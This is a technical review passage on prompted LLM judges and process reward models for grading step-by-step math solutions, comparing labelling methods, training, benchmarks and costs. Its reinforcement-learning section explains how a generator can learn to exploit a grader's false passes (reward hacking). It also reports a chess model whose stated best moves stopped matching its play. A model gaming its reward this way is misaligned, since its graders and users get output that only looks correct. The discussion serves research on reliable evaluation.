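### Longer thinking

More thinking time helps some judges. On the step labels of *Hard2Verify*, moving from the lowest to the highest thinking setting raised gpt-oss-120B's score from 61.5 to 74.6 and gpt-oss-20B's from 59.7 to 70.9. GPT-5 improved by 12% of its starting score. The paper contrasts these gains with voting, which left scores roughly unchanged, and suggests that checking is a sequential task that benefits more from one careful reading than from many quick ones.

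That comparison may understate how well voting can work, because the team tried only a majority vote. For GPT-5-mini, Huang and colleagues found that several checks with the single-objection rule gained more per token than longer thinking did. The checks can also run in parallel, so the developer gets the verdict sooner.

Khalifa and colleagues made the untrained judge think longer by adding phrases such as "Let me double check" and "Did I miss something?" whenever it finished, for up to four rounds of thinking in all. On 200 Omni-MATH solutions from ProcessBench, the judge's F1 began to fall once its reasoning passed 16,000 tokens.

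The two findings are compatible because the interventions differ. With a thinking setting, the model determines when to stop checking, whereas an added phrase makes it re-examine a verdict it has already reached. If that verdict was correct, re-examining it can only leave it unchanged or make it wrong. The phrases aren't harmful to every model, though, since the version that Khalifa and colleagues had fine-tuned for grading handled them much better.

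Rechecking can also help an untrained judge if there is a rule for when to stop. In *Temporal Consistency for LLM Reasoning Process Error Identification* (2025), several judges each look for the first error, then reread their own reasoning and may change their verdict. The process ends when the majority verdict has stayed the same for a set number of rounds and its share of the votes hasn't shrunk. On ProcessBench and two other test sets, this method did better than greedy decoding, majority voting or a debate between models.

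Long reasoning can also be a sign that a verdict is wrong. R1-Distill-Qwen-14B mostly reached its correct verdicts in fewer than 3,000 tokens, while its wrong ones were spread over all lengths, with a sharp peak between 7,000 and 8,000. Khalifa and colleagues attribute the peak to overthinking and to replies that never finished. Hard solutions also take longer to check and lead to more wrong verdicts, which could explain part of the pattern.

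### Replies without a verdict

Small reasoning models often leave their replies unfinished. Khalifa and colleagues counted the replies that were unusable because they repeated themselves, ran too long or gave the verdict in the wrong format.

| Judge | Unusable, OlympiadBench (%) | Unusable, Omni-MATH (%) |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 51.4 | 55.1 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 18.2 | 20.9 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 13.3 | 18.6 |
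| QwQ-32B-Preview | 7.9 | 10.9 |

The smallest model had an F1 of about 5, far below the 33 to 39 expected from random guessing. More than half of its replies were unusable, so the score is weak evidence of whether it can recognise a mistake.

A judge can find an error and still fail to deliver a verdict. In one published failure, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B was checking a 16-step solution for the value of an infinite continued fraction. It identified a faulty expansion in step 6 and concluded that everything from there on was flawed, which was enough for a verdict. But it went on to compute the fraction itself. Its algebra gave the correct value, √2, while a careless numerical estimate gave about 2.414. It kept redefining its variables to reconcile the two values and got stuck in a loop.

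Developers can fix the format without retraining the model by letting the judge reason freely and then restricting its next token to the permitted verdicts. Khalifa and colleagues do something similar with their own trained model. They stop the reasoning at 8,192 tokens, add the question "Is the solution correct?" and compare the probabilities of "yes" and "no". The restriction should apply only to the verdict, so that the judge can still reason first.

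This guarantees an answer, but a judge that has been repeating itself for 6,000 tokens will still have to guess. Sampling a new reply is often a better way to handle a loop, and voting does this automatically as long as most of the replies finish. Telling the judge to check the given solution may make it less likely to solve the problem itself, but the prompts in these tests already asked for a critique of each step. Khalifa and colleagues think this tendency comes from the models' training, in which case prompting can reduce it only to a limited extent.

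A verdict in the right format can also contradict the critique before it. In another published example, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B's critique described one step of a geometry solution as "a bit hand-wavy" and another as possibly unjustified. Its final answer was "yes, but with some reservations", which the program recorded as a plain yes. Requiring a label for every step would at least have made the model state whether those two were acceptable.

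### Linked labels and extreme scores

When a judge labels all the steps in one reply, it generates each label from text that includes its earlier labels. Khalifa and colleagues noticed that after marking one step wrong, a model was more likely to mark later steps wrong even when those steps were correct. They call this step label interference and list it as a limitation of generative PRMs in general, including their own.

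The influence of earlier labels on later ones does no harm if only the first error counts. It matters when a developer uses every label, because one false alarm can lead to several more. Grading each step in a separate call, without showing the earlier labels, would prevent this but would require more calls. Prompting alone may not prevent it, and some prompts, such as the one from Gadetsky and colleagues, require later labels to depend on earlier ones.

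The labels on one solution can influence how the model grades others in the same prompt. When Gadetsky and colleagues put several labelled solutions in one prompt, the model sometimes gave very high scores to absurd patterns, such as an error in the first step of every solution or no errors anywhere, because each repetition made the next label of the same kind more probable. They had to penalize batches in which more than about three quarters of the verdicts were of these two kinds. Developers who grade solutions in batches to save money should check for the same effect.

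Token probabilities can also be poorly calibrated as scores. Scores are calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the steps that receive 0.8 are correct. Khalifa and colleagues report that the scores of generative PRMs cluster near 0 and 1. This is expected when the judge reasons before it grades. Once it has written that a step is wrong, it will almost certainly answer "no", so the probability reflects what the judge has just written rather than how close the decision was.

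Extreme scores are good enough for a yes-or-no verdict but bad for ranking. If a judge gives 0.99 to six solutions out of eight, a program that picks the highest-scoring one chooses almost at random among those six. Averaging the scores from several critiques helps, but constraining the output doesn't, since the score still comes from the same two tokens. If five of eight critiques end in a near-certain "yes" and three in a near-certain "no", the average is about 0.63, which reflects the split among the critiques. Khalifa and colleagues averaged their trained model's scores this way and chose better solutions with four critiques than with one, though eight were hardly better than four.

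## Comparison with reward models trained for the task

In the first results on ProcessBench, a prompted language model graded steps better than reward models trained on labelled steps, although training should have given them an advantage. Zheng and colleagues tested five open PRMs from 2024, whose average balanced F1 over the four sets ranged from 26.6 to 42.1. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which had a prompt and no training as a grader, scored 61.2.

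The PRMs fell behind mainly on hard problems. The best of them, Skywork-PRM-7B, scored 70.8 on GSM8K, where the prompted model scored 76.2, but on the harder Omni-MATH it scored 21.0 to the prompted model's 52.2.

Size explains part of the gap. The PRMs had between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, while the prompted model had 72 billion and eight votes per solution. Prompted models with 7B or 8B parameters scored between 5.1 and 32.6 in the same test. Both Skywork PRMs beat the best of them, but the other three PRMs didn't, so training gave those three little or no advantage over a good prompted model of their own size. Zheng and colleagues suggest that prompted judges benefit from reasoning before they answer. They also blame the labels used to train the PRMs.

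### The faults of Monte Carlo labels

At least three of the five PRMs were trained on Monte Carlo labels, which grade a step by how often continuations from it reach the correct answer. Zheng and colleagues point out that these labels depend on the model that writes the continuations, so they may not suit solutions by other models. Models also often reach the correct answer through faulty steps, so a successful continuation is weak evidence that the step before it was sound.

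The Qwen team ran into these problems while building its own PRM. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team generated six to eight solutions for each of about 500,000 math problems and ran eight continuations from each step. The team counted a step as right if at least one of the eight reached the correct answer.

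This rule can mislabel both false and sound steps. In the cosine solution, step 2 uses a false identity, but a continuation could recheck it and still arrive at 152. If one continuation in ten does so, at least one of eight will reach 152 with probability 1 − 0.9^8, or 57%, and the program will then label the false step as right. On a hard problem, the model might finish correctly from a sound step only 5% of the time. All eight continuations would then fail with probability 0.95^8, or 66%, and the program would label the sound step as wrong.

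The PRM trained on these labels scored 77.0 on GSM8K, compared with 68.2 for a PRM trained on human labels. On Omni-MATH, however, it scored 20.2 and passed only 41.9% of the sound solutions. This is likely because a model can finish a grade-school problem from almost any sound step, but often fails to finish an olympiad problem even from a sound step.

The team also trained a PRM on Math-Shepherd, an older dataset of Monte Carlo labels, and that PRM was far too lenient. On Omni-MATH it passed 95.0% of the error-free solutions but located 4.0% of the first errors. The published percentages imply that it located the error in only 19 of the 521 flawed ProcessBench solutions that end in the right answer.

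Requiring more than one successful continuation made the results worse. Using the share of successes as a graded label, instead of a right-or-wrong label, made no difference at first (40.2 either way).

Zhang and colleagues argue that a PRM trained on Monte Carlo labels learns to predict a step's value (the chance of eventual success) instead of its correctness. Some of their other results fit this explanation. For several open PRMs, including Math-Shepherd and Skywork-PRM-7B, the lowest step score fell on the final step in more than 40% of solutions, which suggests that these models were largely grading the answer. A 72B-parameter outcome reward model, built to score complete solutions, reached 38.9 on ProcessBench when the team applied it to one step at a time. It outscored four of the five PRMs from 2024, although it is much larger than they are.

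### Human labels and judge-made labels

Better labels make a large difference. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct scores 19.9 on ProcessBench as a prompted judge, and 56.5 after Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned it as a classifier on the human labels in PRM800K. They first removed training problems that also appear in ProcessBench.

The 37-point gain somewhat overstates the value of training, because this maths model was a poor prompted judge. A developer who wanted to prompt a 7B model in 2024 could have chosen the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which scored 32.6. The gain over that model is about 24 points.

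A prompted judge can also supply the labels for training a PRM. Zhang and colleagues had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct label every step of 860,000 solutions and trained a PRM on those labels. They trained another on Monte Carlo labels for the same solutions. The table compares PRMs that all started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. The two accuracy columns show averages over the four parts of ProcessBench, calculated from the published figures.

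| Source of training labels | First errors located (%) | Sound solutions passed (%) | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (prompted judge) | 11 | 94 | 19.9 |
| Monte Carlo, Math-Shepherd data | 19 | 95 | 28.9 |
| Monte Carlo, 860,000 solutions | 31 | 65 | 40.1 |
| Prompted judge, same 860,000 solutions | 31 | 97 | 46.5 |
| Human, 264,000 samples from PRM800K | 42 | 90 | 56.5 |

PRMs trained on the judge's labels located the same share of errors as PRMs trained on Monte Carlo labels for the same solutions. Those trained on the judge's labels did better only because they raised far fewer false alarms.

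Training on human labels gave the best result with the smallest dataset, even though that dataset, PRM800K, contains only MATH problems and half of the problems in ProcessBench are harder than those in MATH. Some of this advantage may come from a shared labeling standard, since human annotators labeled both PRM800K and ProcessBench.

The PRM trained on the judge's labels performed worse than the judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. When prompted directly, the judge located about 46% of the first errors and accepted 93% of the sound solutions. The PRM learned the judge's leniency and found fewer errors, which is unsurprising for a model a tenth of the size that answers without reasoning.

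### Keeping only the labels that agree

Zhang and colleagues then combined the two automatic methods by keeping only the solutions for which the judge and the Monte Carlo labels placed the first error at the same step. This left about 40% of the 860,000 solutions. A PRM trained on this smaller set clearly beat the one trained on all the Monte Carlo labels and roughly matched the one trained on all the judge's labels.

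At this scale, the filter didn't improve on the judge's labels. It reduced the amount of training data but not the work of labelling, since the team had to run both methods on every solution before discarding any.

The released models used the same filter and did much better. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B locates 63% of first errors and passes 89% of sound solutions, for a score of 73.5. The 72B version scores 78.3. The 7B model therefore scores twelve points higher than the prompted judge that helped label its training data, though it has a tenth of the parameters and writes no reasoning.

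This is possible partly because two fallible labellers seldom make the same mistake if their mistakes are unrelated. Suppose a flawed solution has seven steps, so there are eight possible verdicts, including "no error". The judge is right 70% of the time and the Monte Carlo method 60%, and each spreads its wrong verdicts evenly over the other seven options. Both are right in 0.7 × 0.6 = 42% of cases, and both give the same wrong verdict in 0.3 × 0.4 / 7 = 1.7%. The filter therefore keeps about 44% of the solutions, and 96% of their labels are right.

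The Monte Carlo method also uses the answer key, which the judge is not given. If a solution ends in a wrong answer, continuations from its last step will almost always fail, so the method will find an error somewhere. If the judge reports no error in that solution, the two disagree and the filter drops it. The filter therefore removes many of the cases in which the judge was too lenient, which was the judge's main fault.

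The protection is weaker for flawed solutions that end in the right answer, because both methods tend to miss the error in them. If the judge passes 60% of such solutions and the Monte Carlo method passes 80%, independently of each other, and both locate the error correctly in the rest, they agree on the wrong verdict in 48% of cases and on the right one in only 8%. Yet the released 7B model located the error in about 290 of the 521 such solutions in ProcessBench, compared with 174 for the PRM trained on human labels. It probably learned to recognise errors from solutions with wrong answers and could then also find them in solutions with right answers.

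Training can also average out random mistakes, since they contain no pattern for a model to learn. It can't remove a consistent bias, as the lenient PRM trained on unfiltered judge labels shows.

The filter alone doesn't explain the score of 73.5, because it brought no improvement over the judge's labels on the 860,000 solutions. The released model was trained on more data, 1.8 million samples according to *R-PRM* (She, Liu and colleagues, 2025). Zhang and colleagues don't measure how much of the gain came from the extra data and how much from the filter.

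### Training without any labels

Gadetsky and colleagues trained a PRM, called uPRM, without step labels or an answer key. They used Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct both as the starting point for the PRM and as the source of its training signal. This model is the judge described earlier, which was restricted to answering "+" or "−" and averages 37.2 on ProcessBench.

The method scores several solutions together. A program packs about 13 solutions from PRM800K, 80 steps in all, into one long text. The PRM proposes a position for the first error in each solution, and the program writes the proposals into the text as "+" and "−" marks. The original model then gives a probability for every mark, taking into account all the text before it, including the earlier solutions and their marks. For N solutions with proposed errors at steps j₁ to j_N, the joint score is

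(1/N) × the sum over all solutions n of [log p(wrong at jₙ) + the sum of log p(right at t) over all steps t before jₙ].

When the PRM proposes no error in a solution, the first term drops out and the sum covers every step. Reinforcement learning then makes the PRM more likely to propose positions that score well. A bonus for spreading out its probabilities stops the PRM from settling on one answer too early.

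The formula averages the single-solution scores described earlier, but the probabilities differ because the marked solutions serve as examples for the later ones. If the earlier marks are right, they show the model what counts as an error, which makes the right mark on the next solution more probable. The same effect raises the scores of the repetitive patterns described earlier, which is why Gadetsky and colleagues added the penalty.

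uPRM averages 48.4, up from 37.2. It located 39% of the first errors and passed 66% of the sound solutions, each about ten points more than the untrained judge. Gadetsky and colleagues credit joint scoring, because the judge and uPRM share the same base model and prompt. But the judge has had no training at all, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of joint scoring from the effect of training on the model's own scores.

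The untrained model does about as well as uPRM when it can write a critique first. With one greedy critique per solution, it gets the score of 50.5 reported earlier, slightly above uPRM's, because it passed many more of the sound solutions and located almost as many errors. uPRM's advantage is therefore mainly speed, since it needs only one pass over the solution and generates no text. Gadetsky and colleagues acknowledge that uPRM may trail the best supervised PRMs at locating errors. The 7B model trained on human labels scores eight points higher than uPRM at half the size.

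### Training a model to write better checks

ThinkPRM is a family of PRMs that reason in writing before giving a verdict, instead of working as classifiers. Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned the models on 1,000 written checks generated by QwQ-32B-Preview. They kept only checks that were in the right format, were no longer than 4,096 tokens and agreed with the human label on every step. Only about 20% of the samples met the format and label requirements. The 1,000 checks cover about 8,100 step labels, of which only 625 mark a wrong step.

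The table shows F1 on the Omni-MATH part of ProcessBench. The two prompted columns use the yes-or-no prompt and the index prompt compared earlier.

| Model | Prompted, yes or no | Prompted, index first | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 5.4 | | 75.7 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 45.7 | | 74.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 67.8 | 76.6 | 85.7 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 55.5 | 69.0 | 73.2 |

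These figures aren't comparable with the other ProcessBench scores in this section because they measure the verdict on the whole solution, not the location of the error. ThinkPRM-14B's score of 85.7 therefore doesn't show that it locates errors better than Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which scores 66.3 on the same problems under the stricter rule.

The gains also depend on the prompt used for the baseline. Fine-tuning adds about 18 points over the yes-or-no prompt for both the 14B model and QwQ, but over the better prompt it adds 9 points for the 14B model and 4 for QwQ. Changing the prompt alone would therefore have given half or more of the improvement.

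Much of the smallest model's gain came from learning to finish its replies. More than half of them were unusable before training, and only 2.4% were afterwards. Fine-tuning can also improve the verdicts themselves. On the OlympiadBench part, QwQ's F1 rose from 50.6 to 73.1 after fine-tuning, even though its share of unusable replies rose from 7.9% to 15.1%.

The fine-tuned 14B model is a much better grader than QwQ, which wrote its training examples. This can happen because the 14B model learned only from QwQ's fully correct, properly formatted checks, which made up about one in five of the checks QwQ produced.

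This selection may not need human labels. When Khalifa and colleagues chose the 1,000 checks by agreement with Math-Shepherd's Monte Carlo labels, the 1.5B model scored 76.5 on Omni-MATH and 75.8 on OlympiadBench, almost the same as with human labels. The Qwen team had trained a very weak classifier on the same dataset. One likely reason is that Khalifa and colleagues kept a label only if a reasoning model's written check agreed with it, which amounts to the Qwen team's agreement filter.

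She et al. used a similar method on a larger scale and tested how well their model located the first error. They had Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct write four analyses for each PRM800K case and kept the roughly 289,000 whose verdicts matched the human labels. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct scored 65.2 after fine-tuning on these analyses, compared with 56.5 when trained as a classifier on the same human labels. Llama scored 58.0 as a prompted judge.

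They then trained the model on pairs of analyses of the same step, one with the right verdict and one with the wrong verdict, to make it more likely to write the first kind. This preference training raised the score to 70.4 but also made the model stricter. It located 65% of the first errors, up from 54%, and passed 77% of the sound solutions, down from 83%.

The gain over the PRM800K classifier is about 13.9 points, not the 11.9 that the paper reports. The paper miscalculates the classifier's average as 58.5, when the four scores in the same row average 56.5.

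One of the paper's examples shows what written analysis can add. The problem is to find the smallest two-digit prime that doesn't give a prime when its digits are reversed. The answer is 19, because 91 is 7 × 13. The solution identifies 19 as prime but never reverses it, then moves on to 23 and gives that as the answer after correctly finding that 32 isn't prime. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B gave this step a score of 0.99, and the PRM800K classifier gave it 0.86. R-PRM went back over the earlier steps, identified the missing check and gave the step 0.05. Prompted judges also tend to miss omissions like this one.

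By default, R-PRM writes ten analyses for every step and averages their scores. It scored 62.8 on ProcessBench with two analyses per step and 67.6 with four. Comparing R-PRM with the classifier therefore partly means comparing dozens of written analyses with a single pass.

### Newer prompted models have caught up

In the tests of early 2025, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B beat every open prompted judge, but o1-mini, a closed model, scored almost ten points higher than the trained 72B model. General models have improved since then. In scores that Sun and colleagues published in 2026, Qwen3-4B with thinking on reached 73.6 as a prompted judge, level with the trained 7B model. DeepSeek-V3.2 with thinking off reached 79.8, slightly above the trained 72B model.

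These results compare older trained models with newer prompted ones, so they don't show that training has stopped helping. A PRM built on a current model might regain the lead. But a developer choosing between the PRMs described here and a current prompted model can no longer assume that the PRM is more accurate. The trained models still do well for their size against prompted models with thinking turned off. Qwen3-8B scored 59.3 in that setting, 14 points below Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B.

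### Transfer to harder proofs

The trained PRMs learned mostly from solutions whose final answers a program can check. *Hard2Verify* tested six of them on proofs written by frontier models. The table compares these PRMs with four prompted judges on balanced F1 for step labels and for locating the first error.

| Scorer | Step labels | First error |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 35.5 | 37.3 |
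| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 42.4 | 32.5 |
| ReasonFlux-PRM-7B | 22.4 | 28.7 |
| UniversalPRM-7B | 60.3 | 26.0 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 34.1 | 8.4 |
| Skywork-PRM-1.5B | 12.9 | 7.5 |
| GPT-5, prompted | 85.8 | 69.7 |
| Qwen3-14B, prompted | 52.9 | 37.3 |
| GPT-4.1, prompted | 24.7 | 21.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, prompted | 26.4 | 16.4 |

Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B drops from 78.3 on ProcessBench to 37.3 at locating the first error. GPT-5 scores almost twice as high on the same task, and the much smaller Qwen3-14B ties with the trained model.

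Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, the general model that helped label the PRM's training data, lost even more as a prompted judge (45 points against the PRM's 41), so a drop of this size isn't limited to trained PRMs. The PRM was 17 points ahead of it on ProcessBench and 21 points ahead here, so the benefit of training carried over to proofs. But that benefit wasn't enough to make up for the PRM's older base model, and a newer reasoning model with only a prompt did far better.

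The paper describes the PRMs as performing well below random guessing at locating errors, but it uses a chance level of 50, which applies only to step labels. The chance level for locating the first error is about 10. The two Qwen PRMs do well compared with that level, and the two Skywork models fall slightly below it. Skywork-PRM-7B also did badly on step labels. Its accuracies on right and wrong steps averaged 38.5%, compared with 50% for a coin flip.

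Among the trained models, UniversalPRM-7B scores highest on step labels but only fourth on first errors. A developer who wants to discard bad steps and one who wants to find where a proof goes wrong could reasonably choose different PRMs.

A classifier's threshold may not transfer to new kinds of problem either. She et al. found that the PRM800K classifier scored 8.2 points lower on PRMBench with the standard threshold of 0.5 than with the best one. On OlympiadBench solutions, its best threshold was above 0.5, so at 0.5 it passed too many faulty steps. R-PRM's scores changed little with the threshold. To use a classifier on a new kind of problem, a developer needs at least enough labelled solutions to reset the threshold.

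More training in one subject can even make a PRM worse in others. When Khalifa and colleagues raised the number of training checks from 1,000 to 65,000, all on mathematics, their models chose better answers to maths problems but did somewhat worse outside mathematics.

### What labels, training and grading cost

Expert labels are the largest expense, and the expense grows as solutions get harder. Annotating *Hard2Verify* took about 16 minutes per step, including review. At that rate, the roughly 8,000 labels behind ThinkPRM would take over 2,100 hours, and the 712,000 PRM800K labels that Khalifa and colleagues used to train a classifier for comparison would take about 190,000 hours. PRM800K's steps were easier to check, but nobody will probably build a human-labelled dataset of that size from frontier proofs soon.

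Monte Carlo labeling uses computation instead of annotators. The average ProcessBench solution has 7.56 steps, so sampling eight continuations per step takes about 60 continuations per solution, or roughly 52 million for 860,000 solutions of that length. A prompted judge can mark all the steps of a solution in one reply, so it would need 860,000 replies. It also needs no answer key, so it can label proofs, which have no final answer for the Monte Carlo method to check.

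Training itself is cheap by comparison. The table sets out the costs for four PRMs and a prompted judge.

| Scorer | Source of labels | Training | Work per graded solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | None | None | Eight critiques in the ProcessBench test |
| uPRM | None | About 5.5 hours on eight H200 processors | One pass |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Monte Carlo labels and a prompted judge | Fine-tuning on about 1.8 million samples | One pass |
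| ThinkPRM-14B | About 8,100 human step labels | 1.5 hours on one A100 processor | One check, usually 1,000 to 5,000 tokens |
| R-PRM | Human labels from PRM800K | Fine-tuning on 289,000 analyses, then 269,000 preference pairs | Ten analyses per step |

R-PRM probably takes the most compute to run. Ten analyses per step comes to about 76 pieces of written reasoning for a solution of average length, compared with eight for the prompted 72B model. R-PRM's 7B size reduces the compute needed for each one, but probably not by enough to make up the difference.

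The compute needed for grading matters most when there are many solutions to grade. In the reinforcement learning runs by Gadetsky and colleagues, each of 532 iterations used 64 problems with eight responses each, or about 272,000 responses in total. A model that wrote checks of ThinkPRM's usual length would generate between 270 million and 1.4 billion tokens to grade them. A classifier would grade them in 272,000 forward passes without generating any text, so using one could save at least the few hours it takes to train within a single run, provided that its grades stay accurate while the generator learns from them.

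## Using the grades in search and reinforcement learning

On a benchmark, every solution counts equally, so a scorer that badly overrates one solution in 200 loses half a percentage point. The same fault can do far more harm to a system that picks solutions by their scores. Suppose a generator writes a certain kind of flawed solution once in 200 attempts, and the scorer rates it above any sound one. In best-of-N selection, where a program keeps the highest-scoring of N finished solutions, the program picks the flawed solution whenever one appears. That happens on 4% of problems when N is 8 and on 72% when N is 256.

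Guided search uses the scores during generation. The generator writes several candidates for the next step, and a program keeps the one with the highest score and continues from there. Beam search is a version that keeps several partial solutions at a time. If a scorer gives the highest score to a flawed step in 3% of its choices, 37% of fifteen-step solutions will contain at least one flawed step, although a later step may correct the error.

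Reinforcement learning uses the scores to train the generator. The reward may be one number for the whole solution or one for each step (a dense reward). Either way, the generator learns to write more of whatever earned a high reward, so if it exploits a fault in the grader once in 200 attempts, training makes that exploit more common. This is how reward hacking starts, with the reward rising while the solutions fail to improve or get worse.

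### Choosing among finished solutions

Khalifa and colleagues compared their ThinkPRM models with the same base models without fine-tuning. In best-of-N selection on AIME 2024 (an American high-school mathematics competition) and 100 MATH problems, accuracy rose more with extra solutions when ThinkPRM-14B chose among them than when the 14B base model did. ThinkPRM-14B also beat a majority vote over final answers and a classifier trained on all of PRM800K.

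The 1.5B version won a similar comparison in guided search, with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct as the generator. That result is weak evidence about prompted judges in general, because the untrained 1.5B model often fails to give a usable verdict. The 14B comparison is fairer because the 14B judge fails this way much less often.

Gadetsky and colleagues compared ten trained PRMs by using each to choose among eight solutions from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. The table lists six of them with their ProcessBench scores and, in the last column, their average accuracy on three sets of maths problems.

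| PRM | ProcessBench | Best of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B | 26.6 | 60.0 |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 31.5 | 60.4 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 42.1 | 60.8 |
| uPRM | 48.4 | 60.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | 56.5 | 60.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 73.5 | 60.6 |

The scorers' results span 47 points on ProcessBench but less than one point here. They could have scored higher, since at least one of the eight solutions had the right answer for 69.1% of the problems. A more likely reason for the narrow spread is that best-of-N accuracy counts only the final answer. A PRM can do well on this test by mostly grading the answer, without locating any errors, and several of these PRMs seem to do this. Best-of-N also only requires ranking solutions to the same problem, whereas ProcessBench requires judging each solution by itself.

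Scorers make more difference when the generator is weak. With uPRM as the scorer, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct scored 14.6% with one solution and 31.7% with 256. For this generator, a form of guided search that runs several separate beam searches beat best-of-N by 2.8 points and majority voting by 6.9. The same search made larger generators worse. uPRM has 14 billion parameters, about fourteen times as many as the 1B Llama model.

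### Scoring by likelihood, with no verdict

A large model can also guide a small one without being prompted to judge correctness. *Off-the-Shelf LLMs as Process Scorers* (Chegini and Feizi, 2026) describes a method called Chunk-Level Guided Generation. The small model writes k candidate continuations, or chunks, of fixed length (20 tokens each in the main tests). The large model writes no text and only computes the probability of every token in the candidates. A program uses these probabilities to select the best chunk, and the small model continues from it.

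For a chunk c of L tokens, the average log-probability under a model M is

ℓ_M(c) = (1/L) × the sum over the chunk's tokens of log p_M(token, given all the text before it).

There are two scoring rules:

- Likelihood-guided selection: score(c) = ℓ_large(c)
- Contrastive-guided selection: score(c) = ℓ_large(c) − ℓ_small(c)

In an invented example, chunk A averages −0.30 under the large model and −0.25 under the small one, while chunk B averages −0.35 and −0.60. The first rule picks A. The second scores A at −0.05 and B at +0.25, so it picks B, which the small model seldom writes but which scores almost as high as A under the large model.

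The contrastive rule resembles a standard statistical technique that picks a candidate chunk at random, with chances proportional to its probability under the large model divided by its probability under the small one. With enough candidates, the output of that technique approaches text sampled from the large model. The contrastive rule is a greedy version because it always takes the chunk with the highest ratio. It therefore moves the small model's output towards what the large model would have written, without checking whether it is correct. The solution lengths on MATH are consistent with this, averaging 652 tokens for the small model alone, 385 for the large model and 492 for the guided small model.

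Chegini and Feizi use fixed-length chunks because likelihoods are biased towards longer steps, even after dividing by the number of tokens. They don't explain the bias, but one plausible cause is that the start of a step is harder to predict than the rest. If the first token has a log-probability of −3 and each later one −0.1, a ten-token step averages −0.39 and a forty-token step averages −0.17, so the longer step scores higher even if it is no better.

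The next table shows accuracy with Qwen2.5-1.5B as the generator and 32 candidates. Qwen2.5-32B supplied the likelihoods, and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored whole steps in the comparison search.

| Method | GSM8K | MATH | Minerva Math | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model alone | 55.6 | 52.8 | 19.1 | 27.5 | 0.0 |
| Majority vote | 79.7 | 63.0 | 26.1 | 34.2 | 4.4 |
| Best-of-N by likelihood | 80.7 | 52.6 | 21.3 | 25.0 | 3.3 |
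| Search guided by the PRM | 92.3 | 69.8 | 32.4 | 43.3 | 11.1 |
| Contrastive-guided selection | 92.5 | 68.8 | 39.0 | 50.8 | 13.3 |
| Large model alone | 94.8 | 78.0 | 50.0 | 52.5 | 16.7 |

The untrained scorer matches the trained PRM on the first two sets and beats it on the other three, with less than half the parameters. The 6.6-point lead on Minerva Math is 18 problems out of 272, and the lead was similar with 8 and 16 candidates. The last two sets have only 40 and 30 problems. With a Llama pair (1B guided by 70B), contrastive selection led the PRM by 4.7 points on average. With a stronger generator, Qwen2.5-7B guided by Qwen2.5-72B, the PRM led contrastive selection by an average of 65.2 to 63.7.

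In all three pairs, the scorer is between ten and seventy times the size of the generator. The large model alone beats every guided version of the 1.5B model, and even in the 7B test its result of 64.1 is slightly above that of contrastive selection. The case for the method is therefore efficiency, because a large model can score text in parallel much faster per token than it can write it. With eight candidates per chunk on MATH, however, it scores about 3,900 tokens per problem and would write only 385 if it solved the problem itself.

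Best-of-N with the same likelihoods became less accurate on MATH as the number of solutions grew, falling from 55.8% with 8 solutions to 52.6% with 32, while majority voting rose from 56.6% to 63.0%. Chegini and Feizi attribute the drop to scoring only finished solutions, when it is too late to correct early mistakes. That can't be the main reason here, because at least one of the 32 solutions had the right answer for 83.8% of the problems. Finished solutions vary in length, so the bias that ruled out whole steps probably affected this test too.

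### What one false pass does in training

Several of the reinforcement learning studies below use GRPO (group relative policy optimization). The generator writes a group of solutions to one problem, often 16, and each solution gets an advantage:

advantage = (its reward − the group's mean reward) / the group's standard deviation.

Training makes solutions with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.

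Suppose a judge gives a reward of 1 to solutions it passes and 0 to the rest. In a group of 16 solutions, it passes all four sound ones and one flawed one. All five get an advantage of about 1.5, so training reinforces the flawed solution as strongly as the sound ones. If the generator can't solve a problem and the judge passes one of its 16 flawed solutions, that solution gets an advantage of about 3.9. Training reinforces a passed solution more strongly when fewer solutions in its group pass.

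A judge with a false-pass rate of 5%, which would be excellent on any benchmark described so far, passes at least one of 16 flawed solutions 56% of the time if its errors are independent. An answer key would give all 16 zero reward, and the generator would learn nothing from the group, whereas a false pass rewards a flawed solution. If false passes are scattered at random, much of their effect cancels out over many problems. A fault that passes every time is more dangerous because the generator can learn to repeat it.

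### A judge that rewarded musing

Rewarding only final answers has drawbacks too. In *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained language models to choose chess moves. Rewarding the move alone raised the accuracy of R1-Distill-Llama-8B from 21.5% to 54.1%. But the share of positions where the model played the move it had rated best fell from 97.8% to 31.2%.

Their remedy, verifiable process supervision, checks the model's claims with a program instead of a judge. They first fine-tuned the model to write its analysis in a fixed format, so that the program could extract claims such as "this move gives check" or "White wins 87% of the time" and compare them with the rules of chess or the output of a chess engine. They tested this against a prompted judge, GPT-4o-mini, which rated each analysis as a whole, not step by step, for relevance, completeness, clarity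 and fluency. Both runs also rewarded good moves.

Two other models then rated Qwen3-8B's resulting analyses from 1 to 5 on the same four qualities. The table gives their average ratings.

| Reward during training | Rated by GPT-4o | Rated by Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Move only | 2.71 | 2.71 |
| Move and GPT-4o-mini's ratings | 2.25 | 2.65 |
| Move and checked claims | 3.42 | 3.50 |

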